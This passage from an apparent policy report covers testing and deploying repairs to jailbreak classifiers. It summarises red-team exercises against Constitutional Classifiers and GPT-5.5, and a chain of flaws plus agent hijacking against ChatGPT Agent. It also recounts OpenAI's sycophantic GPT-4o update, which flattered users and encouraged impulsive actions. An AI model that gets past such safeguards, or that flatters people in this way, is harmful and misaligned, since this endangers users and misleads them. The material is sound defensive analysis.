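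Without the generated variants, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over seen and unseen versions. With the full set, this fell to about 1.3%. When the researchers used fewer variants, they repeated prompts to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from variety and not simply from more training. Switching from the weakest to the strongest model for writing the variants also helped, but less, reducing the success rate by about 40%.

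The retrained classifier refused only slightly more of a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. This result may understate the effect on harmless users, because the harmless training prompts came from the same collection. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly have learned what those conversations look like.

The experiment also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. In practice, recognising them may be the slowest part of the repair. A developer that learns of an attack three months late gains little from retraining a classifier in a day. Attackers who know how the repair process works might also design jailbreaks that are hard for it to learn from. The researchers mention this possibility but did not test it.

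### What later work found

Later researchers tried to automate more of this process, including noticing the attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for prompts unlike those in its training data and keeps learning from them. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier. Some attacks took far more, up to 38 updates for AdaptiveGuard and 44 for LlamaGuard. The researchers also report that AdaptiveGuard was better at retaining what it had already learned, which matters because training a classifier on a new attack may make it worse at blocking earlier ones.

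*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six rounds of repair to a small classifier in a working service. Software behind the classifier searches live traffic for two kinds of failure: new forms of jailbreak, and kinds of harmful content that the classifier was never trained to block. After a person or an automated system confirms a failure, three AI agents prepare the update. The experiments included three threats of each kind. A developer that studied only jailbreak techniques would have missed the three content threats, because users don't need to disguise a request on a subject the classifier doesn't cover.

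The system builds each new classifier from the current one, which it also uses to assess the new training data. This focuses each update on the current boundary between blocked and allowed requests. It may also carry errors from one round into the next, because a classifier that misclassifies an example could affect how that example is used in training.

In *DARWIN* (2026), an AI system keeps devising new jailbreaks before anyone reports them, and a classifier trains on the results. Its developers report that the classifier caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which uses several AI agents that consult stored knowledge about prompts and responses, reports an F1 score of 95.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of blocks that are correct.

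Such scores can overstate how well a classifier would work in a real service. Suppose that half of the test prompts were harmful, that the system caught 95.8% of them, and that 95.8% of its blocks were correct. It would then wrongly block about 4.2% of the harmless prompts. In a service with 10 million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, it would wrongly block roughly 420,000 requests daily. These projects support the idea that classifiers can keep learning after release, but a developer would need to test on its own traffic to find out whether customers could tolerate the wrongful blocks.

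### Classifiers trained from written rules

Rapid response starts with an attack, while Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start with a description of what the developer wants to block. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out forbidden and permitted subjects. Anthropic gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers that fit each category, and another model removes any refusals. Software then translates and rephrases the examples and puts some into the style of known jailbreaks, while a separate process generates more attacks. The developer adds harmless requests from other sources and trains two classifiers on the collection. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop a harmful answer partway through.

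This makes two kinds of repair possible. If people find a new way to disguise a forbidden request, the developer can add examples of it to the training data. If they find a dangerous subject that the rules leave out, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples. In both cases the developer then has to retrain the classifiers, because rewriting a rule does not change a system that is already running.

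Anthropic had 183 active participants try to get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, although nine contained answers to more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a real product.

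An improved version of the classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons, was much more practical. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only its refusal training and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

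A public challenge in February 2025 had a less favourable result. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be a universal jailbreak. The company did not change the classifiers during the challenge, so it tested how long a fixed defence would last. In normal service, Anthropic could have started a repair when the first attacks began to succeed, but the challenge did not test whether that repair would have been quick enough.

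### The version of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that more training examples could not fully remove. The original output classifier saw only the answer, so if an attacker got the model to disguise a dangerous answer, it could look harmless without the request. Attackers could also hide a dangerous request among harmless material so that the input classifier missed it.

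These attacks also made the model less useful. On a test of advanced science questions, one attack reduced the model's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another reduced it only to 49%. These drops did little to reassure Anthropic, because the difference between them suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Anthropic replaced its pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the request. This cut the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses by about half, but cost 50% more to run. To save money, Anthropic then had a cheap classifier check every exchange and send only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. If the cheap classifier flagged a harmless exchange, the result was usually a second check instead of a refusal, so Anthropic could set it to be very cautious.

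In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model already produces while it writes. For the numbers *a* at a given token, the probe computes

*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*,

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A high value of *z* suggests harmful content. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block. A probe of this kind on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

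The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system combines their scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

Combining a probe with an ordinary classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers were more likely to be fooled by the same attack, which is a general problem with layered safeguards. But a probe depends on a particular model's internal activations, so a developer that retrains the model's refusals may have to retrain the probe as well.

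The table compares the three versions. The tests differed, so the attack results do not form a single scale.

| Version | Result under attack | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, tested before February 2025 | No report answered all ten questions in over 3,000 hours | About 44% | High, no figure published |
| Improved version, February 2025 | 4.4% of automated attacks succeeded, down from 86% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
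| Redesigned version, January 2026 | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% | About 1% |

When Cunningham and colleagues tested the new system alongside their own copy of the older design, refusals fell by about 32%, from 0.073% of traffic to 0.05%. Anthropic describes the drop as 87%, but that compares the new system with a 2025 figure of 0.38% that came from a different test. The saving in computation is more convincing, because the new system used only 3.5% as much as that same copy.

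Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the final version. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", which the researchers define as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. It took 30 hours to find. No attack got the model to answer all eight, so this one must have worked on six or seven.

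Whether an attack that answers six of the eight target questions counts as a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues write at one point that a universal jailbreak works on a majority of the questions, and six would be enough. Their statement that nobody found one relies on the stricter requirement of all eight. FAR.AI's threshold of more than three quarters would require at least seven.

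One discovery in 198,000 red-teaming attempts is also too few to measure the new design's improvement precisely, though there are good reasons to expect it to be stronger. At the rate testers found serious weaknesses in the older design, they would find about 3.7 on average in that many attempts. If each attempt were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time even with no improvement.

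Other testers may also succeed where the bounty participants failed. No participant found an attack that made an earlier two-stage version answer every question, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for that version with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic described the final version, the UK AI Security Institute developed what CNAS calls the strongest method yet for attacking closed models. The January result is therefore weak evidence of how well the final version would withstand that method.

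### Repairing one example or a whole class

Suppose customers discover that the cooking assistant will give dessert recipes if they ask for "a sweet side dish". The company could block that phrase, but customers would soon try "a sugary accompaniment". It could instead block every recipe that contains sugar, which would stop both requests but also block recipes for barbecue sauce and glazed ham.

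A classifier trained on one example has a similar problem. Many patterns fit a single attack prompt, including its length, its tone, a particular phrase and the strategy behind it. Nothing in the training data favors the strategy over the others, so the classifier may learn the phrase. An attacker can then get past it by rewording the prompt and keeping the same strategy. This is probably why generated variants helped so much in the rapid response experiments. When phrasing, length and tone vary across examples, the strategy is the main thing they have in common.

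A repair that covers a whole class of jailbreaks also catches harmless requests, because they often share the class's main features. Blocking a technique affects people who use it for legitimate reasons. For example, Anthropic trains its input classifier to stop attempts to set up coded communication, which could also block someone designing a puzzle. A block on a whole subject affects everyone who works on it, as happened to Fable 5's biology users. The classifier Anthropic built for Fable 5's return targeted a single reported technique but still interfered with ordinary programming.

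Developers can make a broad repair more precise by training on harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues found that rules describing permitted subjects were essential for avoiding unnecessary refusals. When they expanded those rules, adjusted the thresholds and varied the training data more, refusals by the classifiers covering the full set of weapons subjects fell from about 44% to 1.74% of traffic. The new classifiers also blocked more of the old attack prompts, but nobody had yet designed attacks against them, so that advantage might shrink. In the separate chemical weapons version, harmless chemistry questions were still refused more often than other traffic.

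A sensible compromise is to block the reported technique narrowly at first, then widen the repair as the developer collects variants and harmless counterexamples. The developer should start with a broader block if the possible harm is severe or people are already using several variants. CNAS notes that defenders facing powerful new attacks often overcorrect with broad blocks.

### Google's case for long-term work

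Google says that repairing jailbreaks takes long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply in AI Frontiers that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class. The rapid response results partly support Barton-Cooper and Gleave, since a classifier can learn to block most variants of a known attack from one example, without new science. Anthropic built the classifier for Fable 5's return in under three weeks and revised the biology classifier over several weeks, which suggests that companies can repair commercial models in weeks. But "a whole class" is too strong, because some unseen variants still worked even in the benchmark. The researchers had created those variants themselves, whereas real attackers would keep changing their prompts until one succeeded.

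Google's description better fits the weakness in Anthropic's first output classifier. More examples cannot solve the problem when the answer alone doesn't contain enough information to reveal the harm, so Anthropic had to redesign the system. The new design appeared about 11 months after the original and drew on research into how models work internally. Anthropic expects jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability to be slow to repair, and these may take even longer.

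Google is right that some jailbreaks need long-term research, but a developer has to examine each report to learn whether it can retrain a classifier this week or has to redesign something. In Gleave's experience, AI companies set their own timetables for safeguard updates and do not guarantee they will act on a finding. They could at least tell the person who reported a jailbreak which kind of repair they think it needs and when they will next review any temporary measure.

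## Testing a repair before it ships

Retraining a classifier on a new jailbreak can leave close variants working, reopen old jailbreaks that the previous version blocked, or make the system refuse harmless requests. To find these faults, the developer has to run prompts through the repaired system and count how often each one occurs. A reasonable plan has four parts, plus a regression set, which is a collection of earlier jailbreaks.

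| Test | What the developer runs | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Reported technique | The researcher's prompts, applied to many harmful requests | The repair does not work |
| Held-out variants | Altered versions that were not in the training data | The classifier learned the wording instead of the strategy |
| Fresh attempts | New attacks by people who know what changed | An informed attacker can get round the repair |
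| Ordinary traffic | Harmless requests like those customers send | The repair costs users too much |
| Regression set | Jailbreaks that earlier repairs blocked | The update has undone earlier work |

Before running the tests, the developer should decide which results would be good enough. People who have spent two weeks building a repair tend to find reasons to accept whatever result they get.

### The reported technique and its variants

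The tester should first try the jailbreak against the old safeguards in the test environment. If it fails there, perhaps because the test account has different settings, its failure against the new safeguards does not show that the repair works.

The developer has to choose the held-out variants before training begins, and it is better to hold out whole families of variants than a random sample. The maker of the cooking assistant, for example, might train on requests that call a dessert a side dish and test on requests that call it breakfast. If a language model writes 1,000 rewordings of an attack and the developer picks 200 at random for the test, nearly all of the 200 will closely resemble at least one of the 800 used for training, so a classifier that has only memorised phrases will still do well.

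In the rapid response experiments, the retrained classifier did far better against the original attacks than against held-out variants, so testing only on the original attacks would have made the repair look much stronger than it was.

### Testers who know about the repair

The developer should tell its testers what the repair does and ask them to get around it. Testers who don't know what changed will mostly repeat attacks they already know, but a determined attacker who finds that a technique has stopped working will try to learn why. The testers should not be the people who built the repair. The researcher who reported the jailbreak is an obvious person to ask.

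Access to the classifier's scores also helps testers, because they can see whether rewording a prompt brought it closer to the boundary, whereas an ordinary user sees only that the system refused. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers these scores, along with internal documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses.

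Testers with inside access will find more than most attackers could, so their results are pessimistic. I think developers should accept that, because the strongest published attack on closed models needs no inside access.

Automated searches can make far more attempts than people can. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years of work for a single AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Testing a repair to one classifier doesn't require a search on that scale, but the developer should record how many hours and attempts the testing took. Without that record, readers can't tell whether testers who found nothing had searched for an afternoon or a month.

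### How many trials are enough

Suppose the repaired system blocks the reported technique in every trial. Its true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

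If a repaired system goes through 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is likely below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A few failures raise the limit considerably.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after 300 trials | Upper bound after 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Three thousand failed attempts with the reported technique give almost no evidence about whether a different technique would work.

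Three hundred trials can also contain much less information than the number suggests. If a tester runs 30 requests ten times each, the ten results for any one request will tend to agree. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of runs per request and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same request. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. New requests are therefore usually worth more than repeats. A run with no failures gives no way to estimate *ρ*, but the developer can estimate it from the test of the old safeguards, where the jailbreak sometimes worked and sometimes did not.

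Grading errors also weaken the result. If an automated judge misses about a quarter of successful jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's judges did, and flags none in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the jailbreak success rate is about 1.3% instead of 1%.

A developer can also fool itself by retesting a repair until it passes. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If the developer responds to each failed round by making a small change that has no effect and testing again, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one round without a failure in ten tries. The developer should either use new test prompts and a stricter standard in each round, or report every round.

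The number of trials can vary by kind of request. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. For a repair, that would mean running most of the trials on the requests where the classifier is least consistent.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts, close to the rate Anthropic reported for its repair of Fable 5, can still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

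1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With a block rate of 99.9%, it would be about 10%.

Real attempts depend on each other, and the average block rate does not show how. A 99% block rate could mean every prompt has a 1% chance of working each time someone sends it. It could also mean one prompt in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. In that case, someone who sends the same randomly chosen prompt 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while someone who tries 100 different prompts still has about a 63% chance. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to try many different prompts and repeat some of them.

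Attackers also learn. If an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each of the first 50 attempts, and what they learn raises it to 3% on each of the next 50, their chance of succeeding at least once is about 87%.

Account bans work in the other direction. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failed attempt gets the account closed with probability *b*. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

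*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account closed, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If the chance of closure is 20%, the attacker's chance falls to about 5%. An attacker who can open new accounts needs about six on average in the first case and 21 in the second, so the protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open an account.

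Bans appear to matter in practice. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes tests in which the company switched off its bans so that UK AISI's experts could keep working. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak that evaded all the safeguards set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's less drastic options also included extra monitoring, stricter blocking for one account, and asking the user to apply for verified access. OpenAI calls action against accounts a coarse tool, because monitors may also flag people doing defensive security work. This limits how far the developer can raise *b*.

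A rate limit slows an attacker down but does not change the chance that any one attempt succeeds. At 20 attempts a day, 100 attempts take five days, during which staff may notice the pattern. Neither bans nor rate limits help much once someone has shared a reliable jailbreak, because the next person may need only one attempt, leaving no failures to detect. These measures therefore make a 99% block rate more acceptable while a technique is secret than after someone has published it.

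### Ordinary traffic

To measure false positives, the developer should run the same harmless requests through the old and new safeguards and compare the results. Suppose the old classifier blocks 100 of 20,000 harmless requests and the new one blocks 140. If these were two separate samples, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 30, so an increase of 40 would be only fairly convincing evidence that the new classifier blocks more. With the same sample, the developer might find that the new classifier blocks 50 requests that the old one allowed and allows 10 that the old one blocked. Chance would very rarely produce a split that uneven. Staff can also read those 60 requests to see what kind of work the repair has disrupted.

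Tests on small samples can miss a repair's side effects. The rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic measured in 2025 was not statistically significant, but in a service with 10 million requests a day, a real rise of that size would mean 38,000 more refusals a day.

A random sample of traffic contains few requests near the line between allowed and blocked, so the developer should add more from the legitimate users a repair is likely to block. For a cyber classifier, a good starting point is Anthropic's list of benign uses, which includes debugging, malware analysis, studying system logs, preparing for certification exams and asking about historical vulnerabilities. The developer should report the block rate for these requests separately from the overall rate, because a repair that blocks one request in 1,000 overall may block one in ten from malware analysts.

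Specialists can identify which blocked requests matter. OpenAI asked a group of cybersecurity advisers where GPT-5.5's safeguards might hinder legitimate defensive work. The advisers wanted much authorised vulnerability research to remain generally available if it concerned the user's own systems, open-source code or a lab, and the output was limited to what defenders need, such as reproducing a crash or checking that a patch works. They thought some more advanced defensive work might be too sensitive for general release but should stay available to verified defenders.

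Counting blocked requests also misses part of the lost usefulness. If a coding task takes 200 exchanges and the classifier wrongly blocks one exchange in 1,000, about 18% of tasks will hit at least one block. A test that counts only refusals would also pass a model that gives vaguer answers instead of refusing. The developer should therefore give the system complete tasks and measure how many it finishes, how long they take and how good the results are.

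A single score that combines harmful and harmless requests can be impossible to interpret. OpenAI tested how often GPT-5.5 followed its cyber policy on difficult prompts that did not overlap with the training data. The prompts included both legitimate requests and ones the model should refuse.

| Test set | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from real use, with identifying details removed | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
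| Artificial | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.975 |

On the examples from real use, the error rate doubled from 3.6% to 7.2% between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. On the artificial examples, it fell slightly, so testing only on those would have missed the increase. OpenAI selected hard cases, so customers would see different error rates. The test also covered only the model's training, not the separate monitor that can block its answers. The published scores do not show whether GPT-5.5 gave more harmful help or refused more legitimate work, which would call for opposite repairs.

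### Regression sets and how they go stale

The developer should run the regression set after every update, since each round of training can weaken the defence against older attacks. The set should also include publicly known attacks of the kind covered by FAR.AI's minimum standard, since attackers will try those first.

Over time, a fixed set of jailbreaks becomes a poor measure of safeguard strength. The developer usually adds each jailbreak to the training data as part of the repair, so the classifier is tested on examples it has already seen. Even if the developer keeps the exact prompts out of training, engineers choose designs and thresholds that do well on them. Meanwhile, attackers move on to techniques outside the set. The score drifts towards 100% and stops distinguishing good updates from mediocre ones.

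Working with the UK institute in 2025, OpenAI improved its monitoring system against a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had found, and measured the system against the same set. If OpenAI held none of the jailbreaks back from the improvement work, a better score would mostly show that the system had learned those particular attacks.

An old set of test prompts is still worth running, because if an update lets through a jailbreak from last year, something has gone wrong. Blocking that jailbreak proves little, though, so the developer needs other prompts to measure progress. It can keep some examples of every new jailbreak permanently out of training, write new variants for each test, and retire sets that no longer separate good systems from bad ones. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, it similarly planned to stop publishing an older standard set of general safety tests in favour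 of a harder one with longer conversations that resembled real use.

The labels in a regression set can also go out of date. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code for all users, which Fable 5's safeguards often blocked. A jailbreak from June 2026 that got Fable 5 to find such a vulnerability might still count as a failure in an old set, even though the answer is now allowed. Someone has to review the set whenever the policy changes, or engineers will spend time restoring blocks that the company meant to remove.

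### What can wait when a jailbreak is in use

A live jailbreak keeps working while a developer tests the repair. A repair that stops 80% of attacks is usually better than none, so the developer does not have to wait for 3,000 clean trials before deploying it. Before deployment, the developer should test the update on the regression set and ordinary traffic, because these tests could show whether it does damage. It can keep testing variants and fresh attacks after deployment, alongside normal rollout monitoring.

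The order changes if the developer plans to remove another protection because of the repair. For example, it may have switched off a biology feature and want to restore it with a new classifier. Restoring the feature with a weak classifier would leave people less protected than they are today, so the developer has to test the classifier against variants of the jailbreak and new attacks first.

### What government testers found in 2025

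Outside testers bring skills that a developer may lack, and they have less reason to want the repair to pass. Most of the public evidence about government testing still comes from the companies. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' accounts of what the institute found.

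In July 2025, the US government's CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf, and found two security flaws. At first, CAISI's experts thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The experts then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the full sequence worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in the user's session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

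That speed is weak evidence of how quickly a developer can repair a jailbreak. The attack took over a user's session, whereas a jailbreak gets forbidden help from the model. The attack also depended partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers could presumably correct in code. But the case shows why testers should attack the whole product, because someone who examined each flaw alone would have reached the same mistaken conclusion that CAISI first did.

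The UK institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was closer to the repeated testing that a jailbreak repair needs. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's code, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain classifiers. Some weaknesses were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material in or out without moderation, so testing the classifier alone could not have found them. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the full system became substantially stronger.

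VentureBeat reports that OpenAI also had 16 researchers with relevant doctorates test ChatGPT Agent before launch, and that 16 of the 110 attacks they submitted exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI used the findings to make repairs before release.

Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK institute successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, and the testers found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but it restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker attack into an effective universal jailbreak. In September 2025, Anthropic said it was still using this result to improve its defences.

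### The tests of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

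OpenAI also states that the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external testing campaigns. Its system card describes those campaigns separately from the institute's test, so this claim may not cover the institute's jailbreak. The claim also concerns attacks OpenAI already knew about, not new ones. Without the number of jailbreaks and trials, outsiders cannot calculate a bound on the failure rate. It is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI repaired something before launch and had some evidence that the repair worked, but that the people who had broken the system could not confirm it.

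CNAS reports that the UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 took hours for single exchanges and days for longer tasks. The jailbreak was apparently not universal in Anthropic's sense, since the company wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal one. Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch. CNAS does not mention whether Anthropic repaired the institute's jailbreak before launch, or whether the institute tested the repair.

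The later repair to Fable 5 had more extensive outside testing. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards before the model returned to service on 1 July. Anthropic has promised to give government partners access to the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that they can test them independently. Publishing figures from those tests would make them more useful to everyone else.

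### Why the deployed configuration is the one to test

The system a customer uses consists of a model, its system prompt, one or more classifiers with their thresholds, the software that connects them, and rules about what each account may do. A configuration is one combination of these parts. Changing any part can change whether a jailbreak works, so a low failure rate in one configuration does not show that the rate will be low in another.

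Developers have good reasons to test other configurations. Switching off a classifier, for example, shows whether the model would refuse on its own. OpenAI evaluated the base model of GPT-5.5 Instant without system-level safeguards. It likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the model's own refusals have improved a great deal, but it does not measure how likely an attack is to get past the complete system.

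A test with fewer safeguards gives a cautious estimate if adding a classifier only blocks more requests and nothing else changes. But Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model, which may answer them, so the developer also has to test the weaker model's answers. The developer may also loosen a threshold before launch because early users complained about false positives. And most configuration mistakes, such as a product that lets some material bypass the moderation system, do not appear when the parts are tested separately.

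Even on the live service, the tester's account can affect the result. OpenAI applies more conservative safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk. A tester who has spent weeks asking about cyberattacks may therefore face stricter safeguards than a new customer and overestimate how well the repair works. Some tests should be run from new accounts.

Before final testing, the developer should freeze the configuration and record the version of every part. Outside testers can then confirm that they have the version customers will get. If the developer changes something afterwards, it should rerun any tests the change could affect and tell the testers that their results apply to an earlier version.

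Once the repair is live, a short check can catch the simplest mistakes. The developer takes a few dozen prompts that the new safeguards should block and sends them through every product that uses the model, including the app, the programming interface and other companies' cloud services. Some can be harmless phrases that the developer has trained the classifier to block, much as antivirus companies have long used a harmless test file. If one of these phrases gets through in one product, the safeguard is probably missing or misconfigured there. Engineers can find this out within minutes without asking the model for anything dangerous.

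## Deploying a safeguard update and reversing a bad one

A developer may test a repair on a few thousand requests, but a large service receives millions a day, many of them for uses the testers didn't imagine. The developer should therefore introduce the update in steps. It should first run the new safeguard silently beside the old one, then release it to a small share of traffic, and widen the release if measurements stay within limits it chose in advance. It should keep the old version ready throughout so it can switch back.

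### Running the new safeguard silently

In a silent run, the old and new classifiers both score every live request, but only the old one can block anything. The developer records where the two disagree.

Suppose the old classifier blocks 5,000 of a service's 10 million daily requests and the new one would block 9,000, with 4,500 in common. The new classifier would block 4,500 requests that the old one allows, and allow 500 that the old one blocks. As in the pre-release test on ordinary traffic, staff should read a sample from each group. If 190 of 200 requests sampled from the first group are harmless, the update would cause about 4,275 extra false positives a day. The 500 newly allowed requests may be false positives that the update corrects or attacks that the new classifier misses.

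Anthropic already runs one check on live traffic that doesn't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system, in use since June 2026, in which Claude assesses each conversation just after answering. On Fable 5, it catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. If that means 1% of harmless conversations, a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day would get 100,000 false alarms. That may be tolerable if the system only selects conversations for later review, but not if it interrupts customers.

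A silent run can't show what people do after a block, such as rephrasing the request or giving up. Staff also can't read every customer's requests. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring system for businesses, keeps prompts and answers in the customer's own storage, where Anthropic can't see them. A sample that leaves out banks and hospitals may miss the work that a new classifier disrupts most.

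### Releasing it to a small share of traffic

Next, the developer lets the new safeguard block requests from perhaps 1% of accounts. The developer should assign whole accounts, not individual requests, to the new safeguard. Otherwise a customer could get different results for the same request, and an attacker could resend a prompt until it reached the old safeguard.

This stage can reveal problems that a silent run cannot. For example, a stricter classifier sends more requests to the fallback model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for business customers, warns that if the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the customer gets a refusal instead of an answer. The extra load might cause no trouble at 1% of traffic but a lot at 50%, which is a reason to pause the rollout at several percentages.

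A small release also takes time to give a clear result. If the old classifier wrongly blocks 5 in 10,000 requests, 1% of traffic contains about 50 such blocks a day. A doubling to 100 would be obvious within a day, but a rise to 55 would not, because chance alone often moves the count by seven or more. At 10% of traffic, the same proportional rise, from 500 to 550, starts to stand out. The release should also cover some ordinary working days, since weekend traffic contains less professional work.

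The developer should write down what will halt the release before it starts. Suitable limits depend on the service, but for a repair of moderate urgency they might look like this:

| Measurement | Halt if |
|---|---|
| False positives in a reviewed sample | The rate is more than double the old one |
| Long coding tasks that users finish | The share falls by more than 2 percentage points |
| Test prompts for earlier jailbreaks | One that the old safeguard reliably blocked gets through repeatedly |
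| Delays and system errors | They exceed the service's normal limits |
| Concerns from experienced testers | Someone outside the repair team has not yet reviewed them |

Only the test prompts measure how well a repair blocks jailbreaks. Live traffic mostly shows the repair's unwanted side effects, because few attackers will be among the first 1% of accounts to receive the update, and those who get past it won't report it.

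To be able to reverse a safeguard update, a developer needs to keep the old version's whole configuration, not just its classifier. Reversing the update also reopens the jailbreak it was meant to stop. If the new classifier blocks too much ordinary work, it may be better to raise its threshold, or to restore the old classifier and temporarily block the known attack text.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

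In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on a small group of users, then released it and had to withdraw it within days. The update changed the model's general behaviour rather than repairing a jailbreak, but OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of the failure.

The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

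The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could confirm or refute this impression. It released the model because of the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

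OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the fully deployed update reached many people in just one weekend.

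The company then changed its release process:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.
- OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised broader tests of behaviour in general.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
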